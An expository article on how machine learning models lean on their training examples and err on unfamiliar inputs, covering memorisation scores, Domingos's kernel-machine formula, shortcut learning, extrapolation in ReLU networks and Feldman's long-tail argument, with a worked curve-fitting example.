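# How machine learning models anchor on their training examples, and the errors this causes on unfamiliar inputs

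## What it means for a model to lean on its training examples

A machine learning model is a program that people fit to examples instead of writing its rules by hand, and its answers to new inputs tend to resemble the answers in those examples. This is usually what its builders want, but it can cause errors when an input is unlike the examples. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained a forecasting network on decades of weather records with the severe tropical cyclones removed. The network then forecast that Hurricane Lee of 2023 would weaken when it was actually strengthening toward the top category of storm, and nothing in the output marked the forecast as doubtful.

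The experiment was deliberately artificial, and models in actual use have severe storms in their training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three recent AI weather models on 178 cyclones and found that the operational ones improved cyclone forecasts in several respects. But the Lee forecast is a very clear example of an error that occurs in many other fields.

### The basic terms

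A training example is one case a model learns from, usually an input paired with the output its builders want, such as a photograph with the word "cow", or the current state of the atmosphere with its state six hours later. The training distribution is the range of situations the examples come from and how often each occurs. An out-of-distribution input is a kind of input that is very rare in the training data or absent from it. Generalisation means predicting correctly on inputs that were not in the training data.

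Anchoring is the pull of a model's prediction on a new input towards the outputs of training examples that the model treats as similar. This helps when a new photograph of a cow should get the same answer as the old ones, but it causes errors when the new input differs in a way that changes the right answer, as with a storm that resembles moderate storms in the training data and then keeps growing. The model learns which inputs to treat as similar, and this learned similarity can differ considerably from how alike two inputs look to a person.

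Memorisation is narrower. It is dependence on one particular training example, so that removing the example changes the prediction. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, work with a precise version. Take a training procedure $A$, a dataset $S$ and one example in it with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$. Train with the example, train without it, and subtract:

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

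Here $h$ is the trained model and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the dataset minus the example. The formula uses probabilities because training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights, so each run gives a slightly different model. An ordinary image of a cow scores near zero, because the model can learn to label it correctly from the other cows. An image of a cow mislabelled "piano" scores near one, because no model would give that answer without having seen it in training. The same subtraction measures one example's influence on another if we use the accuracy on the other input instead of on $x_i$.

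A model can anchor heavily on its training examples while memorising almost none of them. The storm network drew on decades of weather states, and removing any one of them would presumably not have changed its forecast for Lee.

### Stored examples and learned weights

Some models anchor on their training examples by design. An instance-based model stores its examples and does almost no computation until a new input arrives. It then compares the input with the stored examples and combines the answers of the closest ones. The k-nearest-neighbour method, for instance, takes a vote or an average among the k closest. Kernel machines are similar but vary more smoothly with the input. They score the similarity of two inputs with a function $K(x,x_i)$, the kernel, and let each stored example contribute according to its score. With the common Gaussian kernel, the score falls with distance, so the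 closest examples are responsible for the answer, which makes the method easy to interpret, as *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) points out.

A neural network does not keep its training examples. It is trained by gradient descent, which adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, in many small steps that each reduce the error on the examples. After training, the network would run the same if the data were deleted, so it is not obvious that it leans on its examples in any comparable sense.

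Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argues that it does. A training step that reduces the error on example $i$ also shifts the output at every other input $x$, and the shift is large when the two outputs respond to the same weights in the same way. Add up the shifts over the whole of training and the final prediction is

$$y=b+\sum_i a_i\,K(x,x_i)$$

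where $b$ is the output of the untrained model, $a_i$ reflects how strongly the error on example $i$ pushed the model during training, and $K$ adds up, along the path of training, how similarly the outputs at $x$ and $x_i$ responded to changes in the weights. This is a learned similarity in a quite literal sense. The peaks of a sine wave, to take Domingos's illustration, can lie arbitrarily far apart on the axis and still be close by this measure.

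The theorem holds in the limit of vanishingly small training steps, and Domingos leaves open how well the approximation holds for larger ones. A more serious limitation, acknowledged in a remark after the proof, is that $a_i$ and $b$ vary with the input $x$, which they don't in an ordinary kernel machine. Training examples do enter the prediction through a similarity, but because the coefficients can change with every input, it doesn't follow that a handful of near neighbours dominates the prediction. Whether they do in a given model has to be tested by experiment.

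### Why a model must assume something about similarity

If a learner has seen a thousand examples and makes no assumptions, it has no basis for predicting the answer to a new input, because every possible answer is consistent with those examples. It needs an inductive bias, which Tom Mitchell defined in 1980 as any basis for preferring one generalisation over another, beyond consistency with the examples. Gordon and desJardins start from this definition in their 1995 survey. In an instance-based learner, the bias is largely explicit in the choice of distance measure, which determines which examples count as neighbours. In a network, the bias lies in the architecture and the training procedure, where it is much harder to see.

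In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures perfectly: shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). The network learned location, and when the shapes appeared in other places it did no better than guessing. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, could not have learned location, so its different bias would have led it to generalise differently from the same data.

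### Three ways for an input to be unfamiliar

A model extrapolates when it makes a prediction for an input outside the range its training examples cover. That range is easy to define for a single quantity such as air pressure, but harder for a photograph with thousands of pixels. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use the usual geometric definition, in which an input is within range if it lies in the convex hull of the training set, meaning that some weighted average of the examples reproduces it. For points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, new points land inside the hull only once the number of examples exceeds roughly $2^{d/2}/d$, which is about eleven trillion at $d=100$. Using a trained network's internal representation of the images did little to bring new images within range. In ImageNet, a large photograph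 collection, 90% of the test images lay within range using ten of the representation's 512 dimensions, and 1% using thirty.

By that definition, practically every prediction by a modern model is extrapolation, including the good ones, so the term doesn't help explain errors. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that the relevant space is much smaller. In networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, four to eight dimensions were enough to reproduce the activity of the last hidden layer without losing accuracy, and most test inputs fell inside the hull in that reduced space. Closeness to training examples also predicted accuracy better than whether an input was inside the hull. These are small networks on easy datasets. Still, "beyond the range" means little without a specified measure, and distance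 to the nearest training examples looks like the better one.

An input can also be unfamiliar because it combines familiar parts in a new way. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) is about robot-control models that act on camera images and a verbal instruction. The training data tie each task to an irrelevant visual cue, and the test swaps the cues, so that task A appears with cue B and task B with cue A. The share of swapped trials in which the robot attempts the task tied to the cue, instead of the one in the instruction, shows how much the model relies on the pairings from training.

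Other inputs look entirely familiar but have a different right answer, such as a shoe with four stripes where the brand has three, or a well-known puzzle with one condition reversed. These are also new combinations, so the categories overlap somewhat. But nearly everything about such an input resembles training examples whose answers are wrong for this input, so a measure of overall unfamiliarity may not flag it.

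### Errors that resemble anchoring

Geirhos and colleagues use "overfitting" to mean that a model succeeds on its training examples but fails on new inputs from the same distribution. The standard check is to hold back some data and test the model on it, but this can miss anchoring completely. The storm network forecast ordinary global weather about as well as versions trained on the full record, and its defect appeared only on storms of a kind absent from its training data.

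Reliance on a spurious cue, which Geirhos and colleagues call a shortcut, is closer to leaning on training examples. They describe a network that recognised cows by the grass around them, and one that read chest X-rays partly by identifying the hospital, which a metal token on the scan could reveal. In such cases the model uses a feature that has no bearing on the task. When a model miscounts the legs of a five-legged dog, by contrast, the features that make it resemble other dogs are good evidence that it is a dog, and the mistake is to infer the number of legs from them as well. Both descriptions fit a model that judges similarity mostly by background, so that its output for a cow on a beach is pulled towards its outputs for other beach pictures.

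Anchoring also has an older meaning in psychology, from work by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1974. It describes how an arbitrary number pulls a person's later estimate towards it. Language models show the same effect. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, put an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine in front of factual questions. For a question whose answer is 27 days, the sentence contained either 15 or 49. All four models they tested shifted towards the irrelevant number. In the most affected model, low numbers moved the average answer down by 14% of the range of available answers, and high numbers moved it up by 20%. This effect comes from the prompt and disappears when the sentence is deleted, whereas the pull towards training examples comes from the model's weights and doesn't require an irrelevant number.

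### Four tests for anchoring

A similarity curve plots accuracy against the closeness of each test input to its nearest training example. Kambhatla, Nguyen and Choi (2023), in *Quantifying Train-Evaluation Overlap with Nearest Neighbors*, match test and training items in language datasets this way. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, did the same for models that predict how a small molecule, the ligand, sits in a protein. On 2,600 structures released after the models' training data ended, the models succeeded more often on those more similar to the training set. Anchoring predicts such a curve, but the curve could also arise because unusual cases are harder. To check, Škrinjar and colleagues gave a physics-based docking program the true shape of each protein and location of its binding site, and it did about equally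 well at all levels of similarity. This makes it hard to maintain that the unusual cases are harder, at least in their physics.

The curve also depends on how similarity is measured. In *MIRAGE* (2026), which deals with predictions of how strongly ligands bind, accuracy depended on how familiar the protein's family was, and ligand similarity made no significant difference. A plot of accuracy against ligand similarity alone would have shown no sign of leaning on the training data. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) criticizes the protein benchmark because its similarity score describes the ligand's true position, once per structure, rather than the positions the models predicted. A curve based on that score can show where the models fail, but it can't establish that their wrong answers are copies of anything.

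The removal test, which retrains the model without certain examples to see which predictions change, gives much stronger evidence of cause and effect. Sun and colleagues removed the severe cyclones, and they also trained versions that kept those storms but lost the same amount of data at random. The randomly shortened versions forecast the strongest storms about as well as the full ones, so having less data did not explain why the models trained without severe cyclones failed. A removal test alone shows only that the predictions depend on the removed examples. A model could fail in any direction without them, so calling the failure anchoring requires checking where the wrong predictions fell. In this case, the forecast intensities stayed close to those of the strongest tropical storms left in the data.

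Feldman and Zhang estimate that using this test to score each of 50,000 examples separately, with a standard deviation below 0.1, would take millions of training runs. They instead train a few thousand models on random subsets containing 70% of the data, then compare, for each example, the models trained with it and those trained without it. Retraining a large language model thousands of times is still infeasible. Near-duplicates also complicate the test, since removing one of two almost identical examples may change nothing even though the model depends on the pair.

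An edited-input test needs no retraining. The tester changes a familiar input so that the right answer changes, and checks whether the model still gives the old one. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, added legs to animals and stripes to logos and asked models that take both images and text to count them. Accuracy averaged 17%. Two results suggest that this was not just poor counting. The same models made no mistakes on the unaltered pictures, and 76% of their answers to the altered ones were the familiar number, whereas plain miscounting should have produced more varied answers. Newer models can still fail the test. In *BaseRSI* (2026), closed-source models answered "four" for a five-legged wolf in 18 of 21 runs, and the other three, all from GPT-6.1 Terra, gave "five". The test cannot show which training examples are responsible, or whether the bias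 comes from pictures or from text. A pass is also weak evidence once the altered pictures are public, because later models may have trained on them.

The copying baseline is a simple program that returns the answer of the nearest training example. Škrinjar and colleagues built one that takes the most similar training structure, places the new ligand where the original ligand was, and resolves any collisions. On test cases with close relatives in the training data, it came quite close to AlphaFold3, the strongest model they compared, especially when they judged only the ligand's position. However, it used the true answer to choose the nearest example, which nobody can do in practice. If a model only matches such a program, its score is not evidence that it does anything beyond copying. The score doesn't prove that the model copies either, because two methods can reach the same score with different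 mistakes, so one would have to compare them case by case. A model that beats the baseline must do more than return its nearest example, though it may still anchor on a blend of several.

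## How training examples enter a prediction, shown on a fitted curve

Suppose we have three training examples, the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), and want to predict the output at x = 5. The points lie on the curve y = x², but also on many other curves, and any prediction method has to use one of them. The example is small enough to work through by hand, and it already shows several of the difficulties with larger models.

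### Five predictions from three points

The closest example to x = 5 is (2, 4), so the nearest-neighbour method predicts 4.

A weighted average uses all three outputs and gives closer examples more weight. With Gaussian weights of width 1, an example at distance $d$ has weight $e^{-d^2/2}$, which is about 0.011 for the example at x = 2 and far less for the other two. Dividing each weight by the total gives the example at x = 2 a 97% share, so the prediction is about 3.9.

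Gaussian kernel interpolation uses the same measure of similarity but doesn't divide by the total. It adds up $a_i K(x,x_i)$ over the examples, with the coefficients $a_i$ chosen so that the curve passes exactly through the training points. Here, solving three equations gives coefficients of about 1.17, −3.23 and 5.80. At x = 5 the similarity to even the nearest example is only 0.011, so the sum is about 0.06. The method's predictions approach zero as the input becomes less similar to every example.

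Continuing the straight line through the last two points gives 4 + 3 × 3 = 13. This is a crude case of predicting by adding a difference to a reference example. The only quadratic through all three points is x², which gives 25.

| Method | Prediction at x = 5 | Error if the truth is x² | Error if the truth levels off at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 4 | 21 | 0 |
| Gaussian-weighted average | 3.9 | 21.1 | 0.1 |
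| Gaussian kernel interpolation | 0.06 | 24.9 | 3.9 |
| Last line segment, continued | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Quadratic | 25 | 0 | 21 |

The quadratic is the most accurate if the true function is x². If the quantity levels off at 4 after x = 2, as a saturated sensor's reading would, nearest neighbour is exactly right and the quadratic has the largest error of the five.

The training data can't show which method is better, because all of them except the weighted average fit the three points exactly. The weighted average gives 2.6 at x = 2 because it includes the lower values of the neighbouring points. Testing between the points wouldn't help much either. At x = 1.5, nearest neighbour is tied between two points, and the other four methods all predict values between 2.1 and 2.7.

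A curve can fit all three training points perfectly and still take any value at x = 5. The expression x(x − 1)(x − 2) is zero at the training points and 60 at x = 5, so adding a multiple of it to the quadratic changes the prediction by any amount and leaves the fit unchanged. Subtracting 0.35 times the expression, for example, lowers the prediction by 21, to 4. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) states more generally that for any finite training window, infinitely many processes match to any chosen tolerance inside it and differ arbitrarily outside. Its example is a ninth-degree polynomial that is almost indistinguishable from a sine curve between −π and π. At 2π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 12. More examples from the same window could rule out this polynomial, but not every other curve that closely matches the sine inside the window and differs from it outside.

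The choice therefore comes from the method's inductive bias. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for predictions that cross into a phase absent from the training data, where inductive bias, rather than the quality of the fit, determines the extrapolation.

### The quadratic is also a sum over examples

The first three methods refer to the training examples directly, while the quadratic looks like a rule that no longer needs them. But the quadratic has the same form as the Gaussian interpolation. Take the kernel

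$$K(x,x')=1+xx'+x^2x'^2$$

and give the three examples the coefficients ½, −1 and ½. The constant and linear parts cancel, and the sum is x² for every x. At x = 5 the kernel values are 1, 31 and 111, and ½ − 31 + 55½ = 25.

The Gaussian kernel machine predicts 0.06 and the quadratic one predicts 25 from the same three examples, entirely because their kernels differ. Gaussian similarity fades with distance, while quadratic similarity grows: it is 111 between x = 2 and x = 5, but only 21 between x = 2 and itself. The word "similarity" is slightly misleading here, because the quantity is closer to a measure of how strongly a correction at one input carries over to another.

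### Deriving Domingos's formula

That reading of the kernel comes straight out of gradient descent, and it is the basis of the theorem by Domingos. Write $f_t(x)$ for the model's output at input $x$ after training for time $t$, and $w$ for its weights. Suppose training reduces the squared error $\tfrac12\sum_i (f_t(x_i)-y_i)^2$ in steps so small that they form a continuous path. The weights then move according to

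$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\sum_i \big(y_i-f_t(x_i)\big)\,\nabla_w f_t(x_i)$$

The gradient $\nabla_w f_t(x_i)$ is the direction in weight space that raises the output at $x_i$ fastest. Each example moves the weights along its own gradient in proportion to its current error, or in the opposite direction if the output is too high.

The weights are shared, so these pushes also change the output at a query $x$ that was never in the training data. By the chain rule, the output there changes at the rate $\nabla_w f_t(x)\cdot dw/dt$. Substituting the first equation gives

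$$\frac{df_t(x)}{dt}=\sum_i \big(y_i-f_t(x_i)\big)\,K_t(x,x_i),\qquad K_t(x,x_i)=\nabla_w f_t(x)\cdot\nabla_w f_t(x_i)$$

The kernel $K_t$ is the gradient similarity of the two inputs at time $t$. Adding up the changes from the start of training to its end, at time $T$, gives the final prediction:

$$f_T(x)=f_0(x)+\sum_i\int_0^T \big(y_i-f_t(x_i)\big)\,K_t(x,x_i)\,dt$$

This is the starting output plus a contribution from each training example, which depends on the example's error during training and its gradient similarity to the query. Domingos then multiplies and divides each contribution by the accumulated similarity $\int K_t\,dt$ to get the shorter form given earlier. Its coefficients $a_i$ vary with the query because each is an average error weighted by similarity to $x$. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* recommends stopping at the integral, before this last step, because there an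 example's error at each moment is the same for every query and only the similarity varies.

To apply the formula to the quadratic, let the model be $f(x)=w_0+w_1x+w_2x^2$ with all weights starting at zero. Its gradient is $(1,x,x^2)$, so $K_t$ is the kernel of the previous section and never changes. The errors at the start are 0, 1 and 4. After one step of size 0.01, the output at x = 1 has risen to 0.31, and 0.28 of that comes from the example at x = 2, which has the larger error. The output at x = 5 is already 4.75. By the sixth step the output at x = 1 has passed its target of 1, and from then on the example there lowers the output. Over the whole of training, that example's errors, each multiplied by the step size, add up to −1, which is its coefficient in the kernel sum.

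The formula is exact for this model, even with steps of ordinary size, because the model's output is linear in its weights. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* shows this for linear regression, and the quadratic is a linear regression on 1, x and x². For networks whose output is not linear in their weights, larger steps leave a remainder that grows with the squares of the step sizes.

### Training with random batches

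In practice, each training step uses a small random batch of examples, and the usual algorithms do more than follow the gradient. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the formula to cover both. It approximates the random steps by a continuous random process that matches them on average, and derives the same kind of sum for the expected output, with a remainder roughly proportional to the step size.

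Different algorithms change different parts of the sum. Momentum carries earlier updates forward, so an example's past errors keep affecting the prediction with exponentially fading strength. RMSprop and Adam adjust the step size separately for each weight, which changes the similarity because weights with large recent gradients count for less. Adam also has a larger remainder, proportional to the square root of the step size.

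The expected output is an average over training runs, so the result doesn't describe any single trained network exactly. The proof also requires smooth functions. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero until their input passes a threshold and then rise in a straight line. The bend at the threshold violates this requirement, and Guo and colleagues leave a rigorous treatment of this case to future work.

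One explanation of extrapolation failure is that training errors cannot correct part of a model's output if the corresponding part of the query's gradient has no counterpart among the gradients of the training examples. In a demonstration, six ReLU units are trained on the line y = 2x + 1, using 100 inputs between 0 and 1.98. When all six thresholds start at 1, training adjusts every unit and the test error falls steadily. When one threshold starts at 2, that unit outputs zero on every training input, so training never changes it. Beyond x = 2, the unit becomes active and adds its random initial slope to the prediction, and the test error remains higher than in the first case.

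The error on this unfamiliar input comes from the part of the prediction left over from the random starting weights. The training outputs affect the rest of the prediction but not this part, so it isn't useful to call the failure anchoring. A model that fails outside its data may be relying too heavily on its examples, or the examples may have no influence there, and the total error looks much the same in both cases.

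Guo and colleagues also prove in general that, once training has converged, the remaining error lies close to the set of functions the kernel cannot change. The theorem measures error over the training distribution, so the evidence about unfamiliar inputs comes from the small example and from experiments with images. In one experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits classified printed digits. It did fairly well on 0 to 5 and on 8 and poorly on the rest, and it was more accurate where the gradient similarity between printed and handwritten digits was higher. Letters had uniformly low similarity to all the digits. Guo and colleagues conclude that the network primarily memorises and interpolates. That seems to me too strong a conclusion to draw from a correlation, since the network did fairly well on seven of the ten printed digits and no removal test shows which training images any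 prediction depended on.

### What the formula proves

The theorem alone does not imply that a model fails far from its training examples. The quadratic model satisfies the theorem, and if the true function is x², it is exactly right at x = 5 and even at x = 5,000. Domingos describes kernel machines as simply memorising the data, and takes the theorem to explain why networks get worse quickly as an input moves away from the nearest training example. Models with a Gaussian kernel do behave this way.

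*Can neural networks extrapolate?* tests this with real networks. The task is to fill in a shape from its outline, simplified to a single row of 128 cells. Some cells are marked as edges, and the network must fill the stretch between the first and second edges, the third and fourth, and so on. This can be done by counting the edges so far and filling a cell if the count is odd. The researchers designed a network that could carry out this rule and trained it on 10,000 rows with ten edges each, out of roughly 10¹⁴ possible ones. It had never seen rows with twenty edges, but its error on them was about one in ten million.

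That success depended on the network's setup. Two channels per layer are enough to express the rule, but with fewer than eight the network found it only if training started very close to the solution. Widening one of the filters also prevented it from converging. A larger version with extra layers reached a different solution, with an error of about 0.001 on rows with ten edges and 0.01 on rows with twenty. On the full two-dimensional task, a standard image network filled shapes like those in its training data almost perfectly but failed on more complicated ones. Domingos's sum has the same form for the network that found the rule and for those that didn't, so that form can't explain the difference between them.

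The difference is in the similarity, which training shapes. Guo and colleagues trained a network to separate points on a circle from points in a disc just inside it. For a point near the boundary, the 100 nearest training points in ordinary distance were a mixture of both classes. During training, the 100 nearest by gradient similarity came to share the point's class. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* describes an earlier experiment of this kind in which the two sets of neighbours stayed fairly alike, possibly because the gap between the disc and the circle was much wider and separating them required less distortion of distances. Guo and colleagues also fitted a square wave, and inputs on either side of a jump ended up far apart in gradient similarity although they were very close together on the axis.

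The form of a network's function is fixed in advance, but its gradients depend on the weights, which depend on the data. This weakens another of Domingos's conclusions, that deep learning may not discover representations at all because its features are only the gradients of a fixed function. Guo and colleagues point out that practical networks consistently outperform kernel machines whose kernel stays as it was before training, so much of what a network learns is apparently in the kernel.

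With a suitable kernel, even a single example can be enough to produce the whole curve. If $K(x,x')=x^2x'^2$, the example (2, 4) with the coefficient ¼ gives x² everywhere. Every prediction is then a quarter of the query's similarity to that one example, but it equals the example's output only at x = 2 and x = −2, where 4 is the right answer.

### One training image, two different rules

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019), in *Identity Crisis*, ran essentially this experiment on neural networks. They trained each network on one image, a handwritten 7, to output the image it received. Two simple rules fit this training set perfectly: the identity function, which returns any input unchanged, and a constant function, which always returns the 7.

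What a convolutional network learned depended on its depth. Networks with up to five layers learned the identity function fairly accurately and reproduced pictures of clothing and geometric patterns, with some flaws at the borders. Networks with twenty layers learned the constant function and output a 7 for every input. Networks of intermediate depth learned neither function, and their outputs looked like those of an edge detector.

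Fully connected networks, in which every pixel connects to every unit, behaved differently again. For a single layer Zhang and colleagues derive the outcome exactly:

$$f(x)=\Pi_\parallel(x)+R\,\Pi_\perp(x)$$

Here $\Pi_\parallel(x)$ is the part of the new image that is proportional to the training image, $\Pi_\perp(x)$ is the rest, and $R$ is a random matrix that comes from the initial weights. The network reproduces the first part correctly and turns the rest into noise. An input much like the 7 comes out looking like the 7, while one with nothing in common with it comes out as noise. Like the untrained ReLU unit's slope, this noise comes from the initial weights, which training on one image did not change in directions perpendicular to that image.

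Deeper fully connected networks tended towards a constant function. Deep networks without nonlinear units did too, even though they can represent essentially the same functions as a single layer and differ from it only in the path gradient descent takes.

The convolutional networks apply the same small filter at every position, which helps explain their success. One image supplies hundreds of small patches, each an example of the rule "output the central pixel". Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a one-layer network, the error shrinks as the patches become more varied, and that enough independent patches guarantee the network learns the identity function. Consistent with this, networks trained on smaller images, which contain fewer patches, were more likely to learn the constant function.

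The constant network is a pure case of anchoring because it gives the training output for every input, while the identity network shows no anchoring. The removal test would not distinguish them, because removing the only training image would change both completely. Changing the input does distinguish them, since only the identity network's output changes with it.

Training on 60,000 handwritten digits instead of one fixed the problem for the twenty-layer convolutional network, which then reproduced even images that weren't digits reasonably well. A ten-layer fully connected network reproduced new digits and blends of digits well but still failed on other kinds of image. These results may not hold for other depths or amounts of data.

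### Straight lines beyond the data

In a network of ReLU units, the output follows a straight line along any fixed direction from the origin, once the input is far enough from the data. This is because each unit has only one bend, at its threshold, and an input moving outwards eventually passes the last bend.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that a network's predictions usually become nearly straight lines soon after they leave the training range. The paper proves that for a two-layer network the slope approaches its final value at a rate of $1/t$, where $t$ is the distance from the origin. The proof applies to infinitely wide networks trained in infinitely small steps, but the effect also appeared in ordinary networks of various depths and widths. Straight lines fitted to their predictions just outside the training range explained more than 99% of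 the variation.

Such networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, even when they fitted them well inside the training range. On the worked curve, a ReLU network would probably predict a value nearer to 13 than to 4 or 25, although its exact slope would depend on the starting weights and the training. If the true curve levels off at 4, the network overshoots because it continues the trend of its examples. This error differs from repeating a neighbour's output, so a test that only checks for predictions close to the training outputs would miss the network's dependence on its examples.

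Even when the target is linear, a network can extrapolate badly. Xu and colleagues prove that a two-layer network recovers a linear function everywhere if it has enough training inputs and they cover every direction from the origin. When they restricted some inputs to positive values, or held one input constant, the extrapolation error became much larger. They connect this to spurious cues in photographs. If camels appear only in deserts, some combinations of features are missing from the data, and the guarantee no longer applies.

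A network extrapolates better when its built-in shape matches the target. Two-layer networks with units that square their input extrapolated quadratics well. Four-layer networks with the same units did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers. For tasks such as finding shortest paths in a graph, Xu and colleagues found that networks could handle larger graphs than those in training if the designers built the task's nonlinear steps into the architecture and left only linear steps to learn. The researchers acknowledge that this requires knowing a good deal about the answer beforehand.

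Later work has narrowed the straight-line result. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, finds that infinitely wide ReLU networks can extrapolate quadratically when the unfamiliar input is close to the origin. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't carry over automatically to the smoother units now in common use. One of these is the GELU, which is nearly straight on one side and nearly zero on the other. The output of the measured GELU network diverged on both sides, although the unit's shape might suggest that the output would grow on one side and flatten on the other.

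A larger change comes from layer normalisation, a common component that rescales the activity within a layer to a standard mean and spread. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that one such layer anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps its expected output bounded, however far the input is from the data. Without it, the output grows without limit for some training sets. They checked this on small ReLU networks fitted to a sine curve, a line and a quadratic. The plain networks' predictions continued the trend at the edge of the data, while predictions from the networks with a normalisation layer soon flattened out.

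Flattening out is safer, but it isn't more accurate in general. On the worked curve, it would reduce the error if the true function levels off and increase it if the true function is x². In Ziomek and colleagues' experiment, it was wrong for the straight line, which the plain network is well suited to continue. The guarantee also depends on how the network was trained. Ziomek and colleagues show that a normalised network can have weights that fit the training data as well as possible and still produce outputs of unlimited size elsewhere. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that the predictions of other deep networks often move towards a constant as inputs become less familiar. In classifiers, this can look like a return to an average answer.

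### What counts as beyond the data

On a line, 1.5 clearly lies between the training inputs and 5 lies outside them. Balestriero and colleagues found that with many input dimensions, nearly every test point lies outside the convex hull of the training set.

Photographs vary in a limited number of ways and don't fill the space of all possible pixel values, but this doesn't by itself ensure that new images fall between old ones. Balestriero and colleagues tested artificial data lying along a single winding curve, which has only one underlying dimension. The number of examples needed to enclose new points still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the whole curve. On ImageNet, thirty random combinations of the raw pixels put 22% of the test images inside the hull, and thirty dimensions of a trained network's representation put even fewer inside.

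The worked example shows that a model can predict well at an input outside the hull of its training inputs. The quadratic model in effect describes each input by the pair (x, x²), so the training inputs become (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), and their hull is a thin triangle. The input 1.5 becomes (1.5, 2.25), which lies just below the triangle's edge and so outside the hull. Predicting at 1.5 therefore counts as interpolation when inputs are described by x alone, but as extrapolation when they are described by (x, x²). The quadratic model predicts it well in either case.

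Bonnasse-Gahot makes the same objection with two artificial neurons that respond to positions along a line. Positions between two training positions lie inside the hull on the line, but they trace a curve in the space of neural activity and fall outside the hull there. This is why the hull is measured in a compressed version of the network's activity. In those experiments, the better networks needed fewer dimensions, and their accuracy depended more strongly on closeness to the training examples. This evidence comes only from small networks, but it suggests that image classifiers improve by arranging inputs so that new ones land near useful training examples, rather than by becoming independent of them.

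Neither side's definition separates inputs that lie beyond the examples from inputs that vary in a way the examples never did. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) adds a category for the second kind. An input counts as extrapolation if it is a weighted sum of the training inputs, where the weights add up to one but may be negative. The input 5 qualifies because it is 2.5 times the input 2 minus 1.5 times the input 0. If no such sum exists, the input counts as hyperpolation. Suppose the three training points had a second input, temperature, that was always 20 degrees. A query at 30 degrees would then be hyperpolation, and more data at 20 degrees would not show how the output depends on temperature. Xu and colleagues trained networks with one input held constant in this way, and the networks failed even though the function they had to learn was linear.

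## Image classifiers given rare examples and unseen classes

If only one of an image classifier's training photographs shows a bird from directly below, that photograph is its main evidence for classifying the next such picture, and relying on it may be the best the classifier can do. But if a picture shows an object from a class absent from the training data, every label the classifier can give is wrong, and resemblance to training images only affects which wrong label it gives.

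### Why one-off examples are worth remembering

Suppose 98% of networks trained with an odd photograph of a bobsled label it correctly, but only 13% of networks trained without it do. The photograph's memorisation score is the difference, 0.85. For a typical bobsled photograph, the two figures might be 99% and 97%, which gives a score of 0.02.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that a model often has to memorise training examples to reach the best possible accuracy, although machine learning courses generally teach that memorisation is the opposite of generalisation. A class such as "bird" is a mixture of many sub-types, which differ in species, viewpoint and surroundings. A few sub-types are common and a great many are rare (the "long tail"), so a training set contains only one example of many sub-types. Some of these single examples are outliers that won't help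 with future images. Others belong to sub-types that will probably appear again, because their frequency is around one in $n$, where $n$ is the size of the training set. A learning algorithm can't tell the two kinds apart from a single picture, so it has to memorise the useless examples along with the useful ones, including some with wrong labels.

Feldman turns this into a lower bound on the error. Each one-off training example that the model fails to fit adds at least $\tau_1$ to its expected error on new inputs, where

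$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

and $\alpha$ is the frequency of a sub-type. The chance that a sub-type appears exactly once in $n$ draws is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so $\tau_1$ is simply the average frequency of the sub-types that appeared once.

Suppose 50,000 training examples are drawn at random from 50,000 sub-types whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the tenth most common is a tenth as frequent as the most common. Then $\tau_1$ is about 0.47/50,000, and about 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are the only one of their sub-type. A model that ignores these examples and guesses among ten equally common classes gets 90% of them, or 7,650, wrong, which adds 7,650 × 0.47/50,000, or about 7 percentage points, to its error. Even the best possible learner has an error of about 15%, because about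 17% of new inputs come from sub-types that never appeared in training, and it can only guess their classes.

All this assumes that a model's answer for one example carries over to others of the same sub-type. Feldman calls this coupling, and it is a helpful form of anchoring. Nearest-neighbour methods clearly satisfy the assumption, and so do linear classifiers with many input dimensions if the sub-types differ enough. Feldman expects deep networks to satisfy it too.

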